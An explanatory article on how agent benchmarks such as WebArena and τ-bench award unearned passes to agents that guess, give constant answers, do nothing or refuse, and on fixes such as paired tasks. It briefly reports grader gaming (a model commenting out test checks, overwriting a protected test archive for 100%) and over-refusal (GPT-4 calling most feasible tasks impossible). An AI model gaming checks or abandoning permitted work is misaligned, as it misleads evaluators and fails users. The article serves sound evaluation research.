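# Chance baselines and degenerate answers in agent benchmarks with small answer spaces

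## How an agent can be marked right without doing the task

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. It reads a request, runs a command or clicks on a page, reads the result, and repeats this until it submits an answer. An agent benchmark tests agents on a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite, and combines the results into one score, usually the percentage of tasks passed.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 tasks for an agent with a web browser, set on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management pages. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for a retailer and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy to follow and a database it can read and change.

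Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of a run, including every message and tool call, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Most agent benchmarks use an outcome grader, a program or model that marks a run from its final answer or the final state of the environment, without judging the steps. Anthropic found that graders that require one sequence of tool calls are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. However, an outcome grader gives the same mark to an agent that worked out the answer and to one that reached it some other way.

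### What the grader checks

Exact match passes an answer only if it is identical to the stored correct answer (the key). It suits short answers in a fixed format. Substring match passes any reply that contains the key, so an agent asked for a customer's name and e-mail address can give them in any sentence.

When a correct answer can be written in many ways, a language model can judge it. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether an answer meant the same as the key, so that "2h58min" and "2:58" would be treated as the same answer. These judges make mistakes. The blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a WebArena task in which an agent gave the duration of a route as "45 + 8 minutes" and was marked correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

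Some tasks require a change to the environment, so the grader checks the environment's final state. In τ-bench, the grader compares the whole database at the end of the conversation with the single database that a correct agent would have left. It also searches the agent's replies for any strings that the task requires. The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so failing either check fails the run. Yao and colleagues warn that r = 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for real success. For example, an agent can issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but still leaves the right database.

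Coding benchmarks similarly use software tests to grade agents. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bug reports from popular Python projects, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed.

### Why the size of the answer space matters

The answer space of a task is the set of final answers or end states that an agent could plausibly submit. A text field accepts any string, but a question about the colour of a line on a chart has perhaps ten plausible answers. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found small answer spaces in CORE-Bench, where an agent has to rerun the code behind a published paper and report the results. In several tasks, the answer the grader checked for was a label, an axis or a colour from a small and easily guessed set.

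Four invented tasks show how much difference this makes.

| Invented task | Grader | Plausible answers or end states | What an agent earns without working on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does order 1187 include a gift card? | Exact match with "yes" or "no" | 2 | 1/2, by tossing a coin |
| How many of the five open tickets mention a refund? | Substring match with the number | 6 (0 to 5) | 1/6, by guessing evenly |
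| A customer wants to change a ticket that the policy says nobody may change | Final database must equal the starting database | Very many | 1, by doing nothing |
| Fix the bug that makes a calendar program reject 29 February | Software tests | Very many | About 0 |

The 1/6 chance of guessing the ticket count assumes that the agent picks each of the six answers with equal probability. If most such questions have the answer 0 or 1, an agent that knows this will do better. An agent can do better still by replying "0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5", which the substring grader always marks correct because it contains every possible key.

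The forbidden request differs from the other examples because its answer space is huge. The agent could rebook the customer onto any flight, cancel the trip or issue a refund, and an agent that pressed buttons at random would almost certainly leave the database in the wrong state. But the correct final state is the same as the starting state, so an agent can match it by doing nothing. A large answer space therefore protects a task only if the correct answer is hard to reach without working on the task. A degenerate answer is one that an agent can give without that work, such as "yes", "N/A", an empty reply or a refusal. The risk depends on how often such answers match the correct one.

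Random edits almost never fix the calendar bug, and an agent can't pass by doing nothing because the tests are designed to fail on the original program. Software tests have other weaknesses, such as accepting a wrong fix when they are incomplete, but an agent has to write some sort of fix to exploit them.

An agent that answers yes/no questions by coin toss, guesses counts uniformly at random and otherwise does nothing would average (1/2 + 1/6 + 1 + 0)/4, or about 42%, on these four tasks.

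### Four routes to an unearned pass

A pass is unearned when the agent did not use the ability the task is meant to test. This can happen in four ways even if the agent does not tamper with the grader.

The simplest way is a lucky guess. The agent picks one of the plausible answers and happens to match the key, though it might not on another attempt. Mohl and colleagues describe a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, in which the agent must write a program that outputs a single digit from 0 to 9. A script that prints a fixed digit has a one in ten chance of passing. In one transcript, a model tried this and did not pass.

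A constant answer gets the same result on every attempt, so its score doesn't depend on chance. For example, an agent that always replies "N/A" passes every task whose key is "N/A" and fails all the others. WebArena uses this key for unachievable tasks, which nobody can complete in the given environment and for which the correct outcome is to say so. A trivial policy is a fixed rule for producing degenerate answers across a whole suite. Anyone who has the keys and the grader can work out its score without running a language model as the agent.

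Sometimes the wording of a task gives away all or most of the answer. "How many of the five open tickets" rules out every number above five, and a question about why a payment failed reveals that it failed. Background knowledge narrows the options further. Mohl and colleagues found models reporting a p-value, a standard measure of statistical significance, as "<0.05" without completing the task, based on what scientific papers usually contain. This kind of inference takes reading ability and general knowledge, but the task was supposed to test whether the agent can rerun an analysis. Mohl and colleagues group it with blind guessing as "guessing vulnerability". The distinction still matters when calculating a chance baseline, because an agent that reads the question well will beat the one-in-six or one-in-ten rate that a count of possible answers suggests.

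The last route is an empty reply that the grader accepts. A do-nothing agent ends every task at once, with no action and an empty reply. It passes the forbidden ticket change task in the table above because the grader compares only databases, and an agent that looked up the fare, read the policy and explained the refusal to the customer would leave the same database. Language-model judges can also accept empty replies. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that WebArena's judge did so on tasks whose answer key was "N/A". This is a grader error, because an empty reply doesn't state that the task is unachievable, as a reply of "N/A" correctly would.

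Tampering with the grader is a different problem, because a large answer space doesn't prevent it and calculating the odds of a correct guess doesn't predict it. SWE-Lancer, a suite of freelance programming jobs, kept its test files in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password, put in a test that always passes, and score 100% without solving anything. The remedy is to keep the agent from accessing the tests.

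The literature doesn't draw this line as clearly. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides cheating into "solution contamination", where a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the scoring. In one example of gaming, a model commented out the checks in a test so that the test would pass. The definition is broad enough to include an agent that sends an empty reply because it has worked out that the grader will accept it. But an agent can pass by any of the four routes without trying to exploit the grader. One that crashes at its first step, for example, also leaves the database unchanged and passes the same tasks.

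### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025 to help developers find such flaws and help users interpret scores. They based it on 17 widely used agentic benchmarks, faults others had reported, and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist has 43 items: 10 on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. An assessor scores each applicable item 1 or 0. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies all three parts to its own benchmark.

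Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when a positive result from the grader means that the agent solved the task. A score is evidence of ability only if both hold.

This chain breaks when an agent passes a task with a forbidden request by doing nothing, but where it breaks depends on what success means. Zhu and colleagues present the case as their leading example of failed task validity, since the agent passes with no knowledge of the airline's rules, but they also list it as a violation of two outcome-validity items. If success is an unchanged database, the agent succeeded, and the task is a poor test of ability. If success includes telling the customer that the policy forbids the change, the agent failed and the grader wrongly passed it. The second reading seems closer to what an airline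 would want from its staff, and it suggests repairing the benchmark by checking what the agent told the customer.

Three of the outcome items deal with cheap passes, one for each of three methods of grading:

- O.b.3, for substring matching, requires that "ground truth is sufficiently complex to prevent guessing" (ground truth being the key).
- O.h.2, for tasks where the grader extracts a final answer and compares it with the key, asks the designer to minimise the possibility of success by random guessing.
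- O.g.3, for state matching, asks for a target state complex enough that a trivial change will not produce it. Zhu and colleagues suggest a state with several variables or dependencies.

τ-bench failed checklist items O.b.3 and O.g.3, and WebArena failed O.b.3, because some of the answer keys in each suite were empty. GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, passed O.h.2. When Mohl and colleagues turned the checklist into automated checks on transcripts, they found the separate items on guessing redundant and merged them into one.

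The items have no threshold. The assessor has to decide whether ten possible answers are enough to count as "sufficiently complex", and marking an item 1 or 0 doesn't measure how much of a benchmark's score could come from guessing.

A do-nothing agent's score matters most when it is close to the scores of real agents. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, in the version tested in 2025, the do-nothing agent earned 38% and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. A score of 40% on those tasks would therefore be weak evidence of ability. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that a revised suite, τ-Bench Verified, has since corrected dozens of invalid tasks.

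In a hypothetical suite of 50 tasks, 19 pass if the agent does nothing. An agent that passes 20 tasks may have passed those 19 and one of the other 31, or it may have failed all 19 because it carries out every request whether or not the policy allows it, and passed 20 of the 31 that require real work. Both agents score 40%, but the first has shown almost no skill at carrying out requests, while the second has shown a good deal of skill and no restraint. Per-task results would distinguish them but would not show whether the first agent had read the policy before it turned down those 19 requests.

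## WebArena's unachievable tasks and the "N/A" answer

One WebArena task reads "Tell me the contact number of OneStopShop". No agent can complete it, because OneStopShop, the suite's copy of an online shop, doesn't give a phone number on any of its pages. Zhou and colleagues included such tasks because people do ask for things that a website can't give them. The site may lack the information or the function, or the user's account may lack the permission. Earlier researchers had tested question-answering models on unanswerable questions, and Zhou and colleagues similarly wanted to see whether web agents would make unfounded claims when they couldn't find what the user wanted.

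The success rates in the paper imply that 36 of WebArena's 812 tasks are unachievable, which leaves 776 feasible ones. Different agents passed 8.33%, 27.78%, 38.89%, 44.44%, 58.33% and 77.78% of the unachievable tasks, and 36 is the smallest number of tasks that can produce all six percentages.

### From the request to the mark

At each step, the agent receives the request, the current page's address, a list of open tabs, its own previous action and a text outline of the page with every button and link numbered. It replies with one action, such as clicking a numbered link. On the phone-number task, a careful agent might open the contact page, read the footer and search the site before giving up. It then ends the run with a stop action, which has a field for the final answer. Under the instructions, an agent that believes "the task is impossible to complete" should enter "N/A" in that field.

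The stored key is also "N/A", but Zhou and colleagues expected "an equivalent response", so an agent can decline in other words, for example by writing that the shop doesn't list a number. The GPT-4 judge therefore grades these tasks. Its prompt describes a teacher grading a student and includes the question, the reference answer, the student's answer and a note that "N/A" is "a special sequence that means 'not achievable'". The judge can grade the answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and only "correct" earns the point.

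The judge receives only the final answer, so an agent that always answers "N/A" passes all 36 unachievable tasks, or 4.4% of WebArena. This 4.4% is a baseline, the score that a stated guessing rule or trivial policy earns under the suite's own grader.

The score from always answering "N/A" isn't much lower than some models' scores in 2023. TEXT-BISON-001, a Google model, scored 5.05%, or 41 tasks, only five more than an agent that never looks at a page. Zhu and colleagues marked WebArena down for reporting no results from trivial agents. The original paper did compare models with humans, but its readers couldn't see how close the weakest model was to a constant answer.

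### The judge accepts an empty reply

Zhu and colleagues audited WebArena and found that a do-nothing agent also passes 4.4% of the tasks, or about 36. This matches the number of unachievable tasks, which suggests that an empty reply passes all of them and no others. Perhaps the judge counts an empty reply as saying that there is no answer.

The do-nothing agent and the agent that always answers "N/A" earn the same score, but only the do-nothing agent's score depends on a faulty grader. If the grader rejected empty replies, the do-nothing agent would score zero. The "N/A" agent would still score 4.4%, because "N/A" is the correct answer to all 36 unachievable tasks.

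Zhou and colleagues tested their judge by comparing 40 of its verdicts with their own, and they agreed with 39. They also generated 900 examples with dates and 900 with durations, written in different formats, and GPT-4 judged all of them correctly. However, a judge can recognise that "3 Nov 2022" and "2022-11-03" are the same date and still misjudge a blank answer. Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about this testing. In their main findings, they fault WebArena for using a judge without validating its accuracy. In their item-by-item assessment, they credit it for measuring that accuracy but mark it down for not protecting the judge against adversarial input. The item-by-item verdict seems fairer, since the judge had been tested, though mostly on dates and durations rather than blank answers.

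Zhu and colleagues also criticize WebArena's substring matching, which passes a reply that lists every possible answer. They estimate that the string-matching and judging faults together overstate performance by 1.4 to 5.2%. If those are percentage points, that is 11 to 42 tasks.

The 4.4% is what an agent can score by doing nothing, not how much the blank-reply fault raised any real agent's score, because an agent that would have answered "N/A" anyway gains nothing from the fault. The original results also suggest that the fault had little effect in 2023. Zhou and colleagues stopped a run after 30 steps, or earlier if the agent kept repeating itself or issuing invalid actions, and they list these among the usual failures of GPT-3.5 when it had no instruction about impossible tasks. Yet GPT-3.5 passed only 3 of the 36 unachievable tasks in that condition. It would probably have done much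 better if every run that stalled without an answer had counted as a pass.

### Telling the agent that a task may be impossible

The sentence about answering "N/A" greatly affected the results. Zhou and colleagues call it the "UA hint" (for "unachievable") and ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without it. The table gives their results for agents that reasoned step by step before each action, with task counts calculated from the published percentages.

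| Model | Hint | Unachievable tasks passed (of 36) | Feasible tasks passed (of 776) | Overall score | Share of passes from unachievable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEXT-BISON-001 | Yes | 10 | 31 | 5.05% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 21 | 50 | 8.75% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 3 | 47 | 6.16% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 28 | 67 | 11.70% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | No | 16 | 101 | 14.41% | 14% |

With the hint, GPT-4 passed 12 more unachievable tasks but 34 fewer feasible ones, so its overall score fell. Zhou and colleagues read the transcripts and found that GPT-4 often stopped early because it had concluded that the task couldn't be done. It wrongly called 54.9% of the feasible tasks (about 426) impossible, which they attribute mainly to the hint.

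Without the hint, GPT-4 passed 16 unachievable tasks by explaining in its own words why it couldn't comply. GPT-3.5 rarely did that, and tended to invent an answer or get stuck. With the hint, GPT-3.5 passed 18 more unachievable tasks and did no worse on the feasible ones. Its score rose from 6.16% to 8.75%, and almost all of the increase came from answering "N/A" more often. Someone who saw only the total scores might think the hint made GPT-3.5 better at using websites and GPT-4 worse.

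These models are old, and their results don't show what agents can do now. The samples are also small. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes their output partly random, and 28 passes out of 36 is compatible with an underlying success rate of about 62% to 88% (95% interval). The human result is even less certain. Five computer science students, working from nearly the same instructions, recognised all the unachievable tasks in a sample of 170, but the published percentages imply that there were only seven.

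### What the total score hides

An agent can make two opposite mistakes here. It can fail to recognise an impossible task, or it can give up on a possible one. The overall score adds the results together, so an agent can make up for more of one mistake by making less of the other. A two-by-two table keeps them apart. These are the approximate counts for GPT-4 with the hint, treating each pass on an unachievable task as a declaration that the task was impossible:

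| | Agent declared the task impossible | Agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Unachievable task (36) | 28, all correct | 8, all wrong |
| Feasible task (776) | 426, all wrong | 350, of which 67 passed |

GPT-4 declared 454 tasks impossible and was right about 28 of them, or 6%. Those 28 made up 78% of the unachievable tasks. An agent that called every task impossible would be right 4.4% of the time. If GPT-4 had picked its 454 tasks at random, it would have caught about 20 of the unachievable ones. So it had some ability to tell the two kinds of task apart, but much less than the 78% suggests.

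Zhou and colleagues give no matching figure for the run without the hint. GPT-4 failed 675 feasible tasks in that run, giving up on some and making mistakes on others, but the success rates don't show how many of each there were. An evaluator needs to record how often an agent declares feasible tasks impossible, as well as how often it passes each kind of task.

The trade can also be written as a formula. Let *c* be the share of unachievable tasks that the agent catches, *g* the share of feasible tasks that it gives up on, and *s* its success rate on the feasible tasks that it doesn't give up on. Then

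score = [36*c* + 776(1 − *g*)*s*] / 812.

For GPT-4 with the hint, *c* is 0.78, *g* is 0.55 and *s* is 67/350, or about 0.19, which gives the reported 11.7%.

A weak agent loses little by giving up on feasible tasks, because it would have failed most of them anyway. An agent might pass 101 feasible tasks, the number GPT-4 passed without the hint, and recognize none of the impossible ones. If a change to its instructions made it recognize all 36 impossible tasks but also abandon some feasible tasks at random, it could abandon about 36% of the feasible tasks before its score fell below where it started. An agent that passes 580 feasible tasks could abandon only about 6%. This helps to explain why the hint raised GPT-3.5's score, although GPT-3.5 also did slightly better on the feasible tasks, which the formula alone wouldn't predict.

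Whether the hint raises the total score also depends on the share of tasks that are unachievable. With the hint, GPT-4 passed 77.78% of unachievable tasks and 8.63% of feasible ones; without it, the rates were 44.44% and 13.02%. If those rates held in other suites, the two versions would tie when about 12% of tasks were unachievable. Above that share, the version with the hint would score higher, even though it gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks. The version without the hint scores higher on WebArena because only 4.4% of the benchmark's tasks are unachievable. The paper gives no evidence that this share reflects how often real users ask for impossible tasks, so the total score is a poor guide to which version would serve them better.

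### How much the 36 tasks matter now

GPT-4 had the best 2023 result, 14.41%, which is 117 tasks passed. The 36 unachievable tasks could have accounted for up to 31% of those passes, but GPT-4 passed only 16 of them, or 14% of its total. It may have searched the site properly before answering "N/A" on some of those 16.

Unachievable tasks make up a smaller share of an agent's passes as it completes more of the feasible ones. The highest score on Steel.dev's WebArena leaderboard in October 2026 is 74.3%, reported in February 2026 for WebTactix, an agent that runs on DeepSeek v3.2. The WebTactix project counted 594 passes. Even if the agent had passed all 36 unachievable tasks without working on any of them, they would account for 6% of its passes.

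The unachievable tasks could still affect the ranking. They are worth 4.4 points, and just over three points separate the top three agents, WebTactix (74.3%), OpAgent (71.6%) and ColorBrowserAgent (71.2%). A tendency to give up too easily or too rarely could change the order even if the agents used websites equally well. The scores also have different denominators. WebTactix's score leaves out 13 tasks that the project listed as "N/A", and the leaderboard doesn't explain why. If those tasks counted as failures, its score would be 73.2%, and its lead over OpAgent would shrink from 2.7 points to 1.6.

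### WebArena Verified

ServiceNow, a business software company, has released a corrected version of the suite that keeps the original websites. According to *WebArena Verified* (2025), the team audited all 812 tasks, repaired faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* explains that exact matching replaces both substring matching and the language-model judge. The matcher first converts dates, currencies and other common types to a standard form, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. Much of what WebArena had needed GPT-4 for was recognizing such equivalents, which a program can do reliably.

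The agent no longer ends with free text. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* sets out a structured reply with four fields:

- the type of task, which is to retrieve information, change something or navigate to a page
- a status, which is either success or an error code
- the data retrieved, if any
- an optional explanation of what went wrong

Checking the task type that the agent reports helps catch misunderstood requests. In the original suite, an agent that should have retrieved data could pass just by reaching the right page. In the new version, it fails because it reports the task as navigation, while the answer key lists it as retrieval.

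ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* replaces "N/A" with five status codes: not found, action not allowed, permission denied, data validation error and unknown error. If a user asks for invoices from months that have none, the correct status is "not found". If a user who isn't an administrator asks to delete a project, it is "permission denied". The agent has to choose the code itself, and the grader requires an exact match. The grader ignores the written explanation, so a wrong code fails even if the agent explains the problem well.

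ServiceNow changed the grader because, it argues, the old one let an agent get credit for "N/A" after minimal exploration, which produced "high recall but low precision for failures". Recall is the share of impossible tasks that the agent identifies, and precision is the share of its "impossible" verdicts that are right. The GPT-4 results fit this explanation, since GPT-4 with the hint had 78% recall and 6% precision.

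The new format prevents an empty reply from passing, because a blank has no status to match. Every run also ends with a status, so an evaluator can fill in the two-by-two table, including how often an agent returns an error code on a feasible task, without reading the transcripts. That count may be more useful than before, because every agent now has to know the error codes to reply. In effect, the hint is part of the format, so the test can no longer be run without it.

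Exact matching can also fail an agent that understood the problem. Suppose a site shows a "not found" page to anyone without permission to see a private project. An agent asked to delete that project could reasonably report "not found" when the key is "permission denied". The old judge would have accepted a sensible explanation in either case. *WebArena Verified* reports that the whole revision reduced false negatives (correct work marked as wrong) by about 11% on the one agent it tested. That figure covers every kind of repair, so it doesn't show whether the error codes alone made the marking more or less accurate.

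### What a constant error code would earn

An agent can still send the same error code every time. ServiceNow estimates that a naive guess among M codes would match "intuitively ~1/M" of the time. With five codes and 36 unachievable tasks, that is about 7 tasks, or 0.9% of the suite.

This estimate is right for an agent that picks a code at random on each task. An agent that always sends the most common code will do at least as well, and usually better. Even if the keys were spread as evenly as possible, one of the five codes would be correct for at least 8 of the 36 tasks. If all 36 had the same key, the change from "N/A" would have achieved nothing against this policy. The best constant code would therefore match between 8 and 36 tasks, or between 1.0% and 4.4% of the suite, assuming that the audit left the number of unachievable tasks unchanged.

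The actual figure is probably well above the minimum. "Unknown error" is probably seldom the correct key, since the designers knew why each task was impossible. If many of the tasks resemble the one about the phone number, "not found" will be common. The task type offers some protection, because an agent that always reports retrieval will fail on requests to change something. But the request usually makes the type obvious, so an agent could report the correct type after reading one sentence, without ever opening the site.

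ServiceNow presents its 1/M as an intuition and gives no measured score for a constant code. The score would be easy to compute by running one fixed reply per code and task type through the grader, which works offline and needs no language model. WebArena Verified Hard, a smaller set of difficult tasks, would be worth scoring separately because its share of unachievable tasks may differ from the full suite's. The size of that set is unclear because *WebArena Verified* reports 137 tasks and the project's website reports 258.

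## Tasks passed by doing nothing or refusing

τ-bench has no "N/A" key. When a customer asks for something that the policy forbids, a good agent turns the request down and leaves the database alone, but on many of these tasks the grader checks only the database. WebArena let a do-nothing agent through because its judge misread blank replies. τ-bench's grader makes no such mistake. It compares two databases, finds them identical and gives the point.

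### From the conversation to the mark

For each task, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction that tells the simulated customer what to ask for, and an answer key. The key lists the database changes a correct agent would make and any strings its replies must contain. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do either the return or the exchange, but not both, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The key's only database change is the return of the water bottle, and the required strings are "54.04" and "41.64".

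The grader checks the database and the required strings when the simulated customer ends the conversation. The agent can look up any information before then, because reading doesn't alter the database.

The list of database changes to make and the list of strings to search for can both be empty, in which case any conversation that leaves the database unchanged earns full marks.

Zhu and colleagues describe a task of this kind, in which a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, find that the ticket is non-refundable and decline. The key lists no changes and no strings, so the grading rule gives these marks:

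| What the agent does | Database afterwards | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking, checks the policy and explains why it can't refund the ticket | Unchanged | Pass |
| Refuses at once without looking anything up | Unchanged | Pass |
| Sends an empty reply and stops | Unchanged | Pass |
| Tells the customer that the refund is on its way, but calls no tool | Unchanged | Pass |
| Cancels the flight and refunds the ticket | Changed | Fail |

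An airline would want only the first of these. The fourth may be worse than not replying, because the customer leaves expecting money that won't arrive.

The task still tests whether the agent refrains from acting when it should, though not whether it knows why. Yao and colleagues built some of the policy's rules into the tools, so that an unknown payment method returns an error, but they left other rules for the agent to apply. An agent that grants every request will break some of the rules left to it and fail.

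A task can include a forbidden request and still fail an agent that does nothing. In another airline example, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets, but she booked less than 24 hours ago, so she may still cancel. In the sample conversation, the agent refuses the change, offers to cancel and rebook, and cancels the booking once she agrees to the cancellation. A do-nothing agent would fail because the booking would still be active at the end. Task writers can therefore stop do-nothing agents from passing, without changing the grader, by giving the customer a permitted second choice.

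### What the do-nothing agent scored

The do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50). Zhu and colleagues found that it passed only 6% of the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). Repeated attempts don't change either figure. The GPT-4o agent in the original paper scored about 35% on airline and 61% on retail. The problem is therefore serious for the airline tasks and fairly small for the retail ones, and a single τ-bench average would hide this difference.

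In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested the retail grader without running a model. A stored conversation that had passed still scored 1, but it scored 0 when they corrupted one of its database changes. A conversation with a wrong required answer also scored 0. The grader therefore catches wrong work, but it passed an empty run on 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%).

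Neither paper explains why one found about seven tasks and the other five. Both describe the same kind of task, with no change to make and no text to supply, so the definition isn't the reason. Zhang and colleagues did their work more than a year later, and small edits to the task files in between could explain the difference. The gap matters little here, but it's a good reason to publish a baseline with the version of the suite it came from.

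Zhang and colleagues marked the "null floor" item as a pass on their audit card for τ-bench because they saw no "shape floor", meaning credit for output that merely has the right form. Someone who read only the card would miss the five tasks.

Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard also omits the do-nothing score of 38%. It lists 26 runs with scores from 10% to 56%. Thirteen of them are below 38%, including one of GPT-5 at 30% and one of Claude Opus 4.1 at 32%. Other runs of these models scored higher, with GPT-5 at 48% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 50 to 54%, perhaps because different software was running them.

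These low scores show that not every agent passes the free tasks. The lowest-scoring run passed 5 tasks, so if the suite contained the same 19 free tasks that Zhu and colleagues found, that run failed at least 14 of them. An agent can fail a free task only by changing the database when it shouldn't, or by crashing in a way that the evaluation software records as a failure. A score under 38% is therefore evidence of unwanted changes or crashes, and may be a poor measure of how well the agent books flights.

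### Later versions of τ-bench

Princeton has also published *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that the other 24 have known faults. Some of the removed tasks had wrong answer keys, such as incorrect passenger details. In others, the key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy doesn't let anyone cancel. Princeton also removed ambiguous requests and tasks that were impossible because they referred to past dates.

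The cleaning raised the average score from 44% to 62%, with thirteen agents listed on each page. If these are the same thirteen agents, they passed only about a quarter of the removed tasks. Most of the faults seem to have lowered scores, whereas a no-change task raises them because agents can pass it by doing nothing.

Princeton doesn't list "an empty run passes" among its reasons for removing a task, so a forbidden request with a correct key and no required text would have stayed in. The cleaning may even have raised the do-nothing agent's pass rate, because it removed forbidden cancellations whose keys required a change, and the agent fails every task with such a key.

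The page gives no do-nothing score for the 26 tasks in the cleaned set. It could be anywhere from 0%, if all 19 tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing were removed, to 73%, if all 19 remain. If the faults were unrelated to whether doing nothing passes a task, the score would be about 38%. The weakest agents score between 32% and 45%, so without the do-nothing score, we can't tell whether they beat an agent that does nothing. Measuring it would take 26 empty runs through the grader and no language model.

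The benchmark's maintainers have also changed the grading. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents two releases of the successor, τ²-bench, which has 114 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 new tasks for a telecoms company. The October 2025 release kept the original pair of checks for retail and airline. In the March 2026 release, 112 of the 114 retail tasks combine the database check with written assertions that a language model judges. A silent agent would fail an assertion such as "the agent told the customer that the order can't be changed".

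However, only 40 of the 114 retail tasks have any assertions. Another 72 have an empty assertion list and two use the database check alone, so the database determines the score on 74 tasks. An agent that does nothing still passes any of those 74 where the correct outcome is no change. Checking assertions also means using a language-model judge again, and experience with WebArena suggests testing that judge on blank replies before relying on it.

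The March release kept the original checks for the airline tasks, where the problem was worst. It edited some of the tasks, so the 38% may no longer hold, but an agent can still pass an airline task by doing nothing if the task has no expected change and no required text. The telecoms tasks instead require certain conditions to hold at the end, and 20 of them also require particular actions. If a condition is false at the start, as when a customer's phone doesn't work, the agent has to do something to pass.

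None of these repaired versions seems to have a published do-nothing score, so it's unclear how much of the problem the repairs removed.

### Suites where inaction is always right

Some benchmarks test only whether an agent holds back when it should. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* introduces FixedBench, which gives coding agents 200 reports for bugs that are already fixed. The right response is to leave the code alone. According to ETH SRI, the ETH Zurich research group behind the benchmark, any meaningful change to the code counts as a failure, although agents may edit tests and documentation.

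The five models in the paper made undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases. A do-nothing agent makes none, so it would score 100%. FixedBench still measures a real fault, needless edits, and it does so directly because the code in every task has already been fixed. But its score doesn't distinguish an agent that checked the code from one that simply tends to do less.

In the paper, telling agents to reproduce the bug before patching it reduced needless edits, but the agents then also left the code alone when the bug was only partly fixed and still needed a patch. An evaluator who looked only at the fully fixed bugs would have counted the instruction as a clear improvement. WebArena's hint about impossible tasks had a similar effect on GPT-4.

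Function-calling benchmarks face the same risk when they include requests that none of the available functions can serve. But when a task requires a call, empty submissions are easy to catch. Zhang and colleagues tried five prepared answers on each of 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can write a correct call to a program's function. The correct call always passed, and calls with wrong names, wrong values or no arguments always failed.

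If no function fits a request, the correct answer is to make no call, so an agent that never calls anything gets every such request right. Its overall score equals those requests' share of the suite. If the benchmark averages categories instead of tasks, and one of its five categories consists of these requests, that category counts for 20% of the total, however few tasks it contains.

### Refusing everything on a safety suite

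An agent that refuses everything looks perfectly safe on a suite that contains only harmful requests. *SafeArena* (2025), which tests web agents, guards against this by including safe tasks and reporting completion rates for both kinds. An agent that always refuses completes 0% of each, which is the best possible result on the harmful tasks but the worst on the safe ones.

A low completion rate on harmful tasks can also mean that the agent isn't good enough to carry them out. *SafeArena* therefore measures refusals separately, using GPT-4o to flag them in each transcript. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 57% of the harmful requests, which helps explain why it completed fewer of them than other models did. Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused, so its failures on harmful tasks are more likely due to a lack of skill. A more capable model that refused as rarely would be more dangerous.

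*BLINDSPOT* (2026), another safety suite for agents, uses a language-model judge to label whether the agent refused a legitimate request without a valid reason, refused for a good reason such as a policy or a hazard, or didn't refuse. An always-refuse agent would get the first label on every safe request. These labels are more informative than a single refusal rate if the suite contains enough safe requests and the judge is reliable.

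Both approaches still give the reader two numbers to combine. If a benchmark averages them over equal numbers of harmful and safe tasks, an agent that always refuses or always complies can score 50%.

### Pairing each forbidden request with a permitted one

A benchmark can avoid rewarding agents that always refuse or do nothing by pairing each forbidden request with a similar permitted one and giving credit only when the agent gets both right. For example, two airline customers with basic economy tickets might ask to cancel in the same words, one three days after booking and the other 20 hours after. If these tickets can be cancelled only within 24 hours of booking, the agent should refuse the first request and grant the second.

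| Policy | Forbidden request | Permitted twin | Average of the two | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always cancel | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin for each request | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Check the booking date | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any policy that responds the same way to both requests gets one of them wrong and scores zero. An agent that acts on each request with probability *p*, regardless of content, gets the permitted request right with probability *p* and the forbidden one with probability 1 − *p*. Its pair score is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1/4 when *p* = 1/2. If the agent succeeds at the permitted action only a fraction *s* of the times it tries, the score falls to *s* × *p*(1 − *p*). The two requests must come in separate runs, since an agent that saw them together could refuse one and grant the other.

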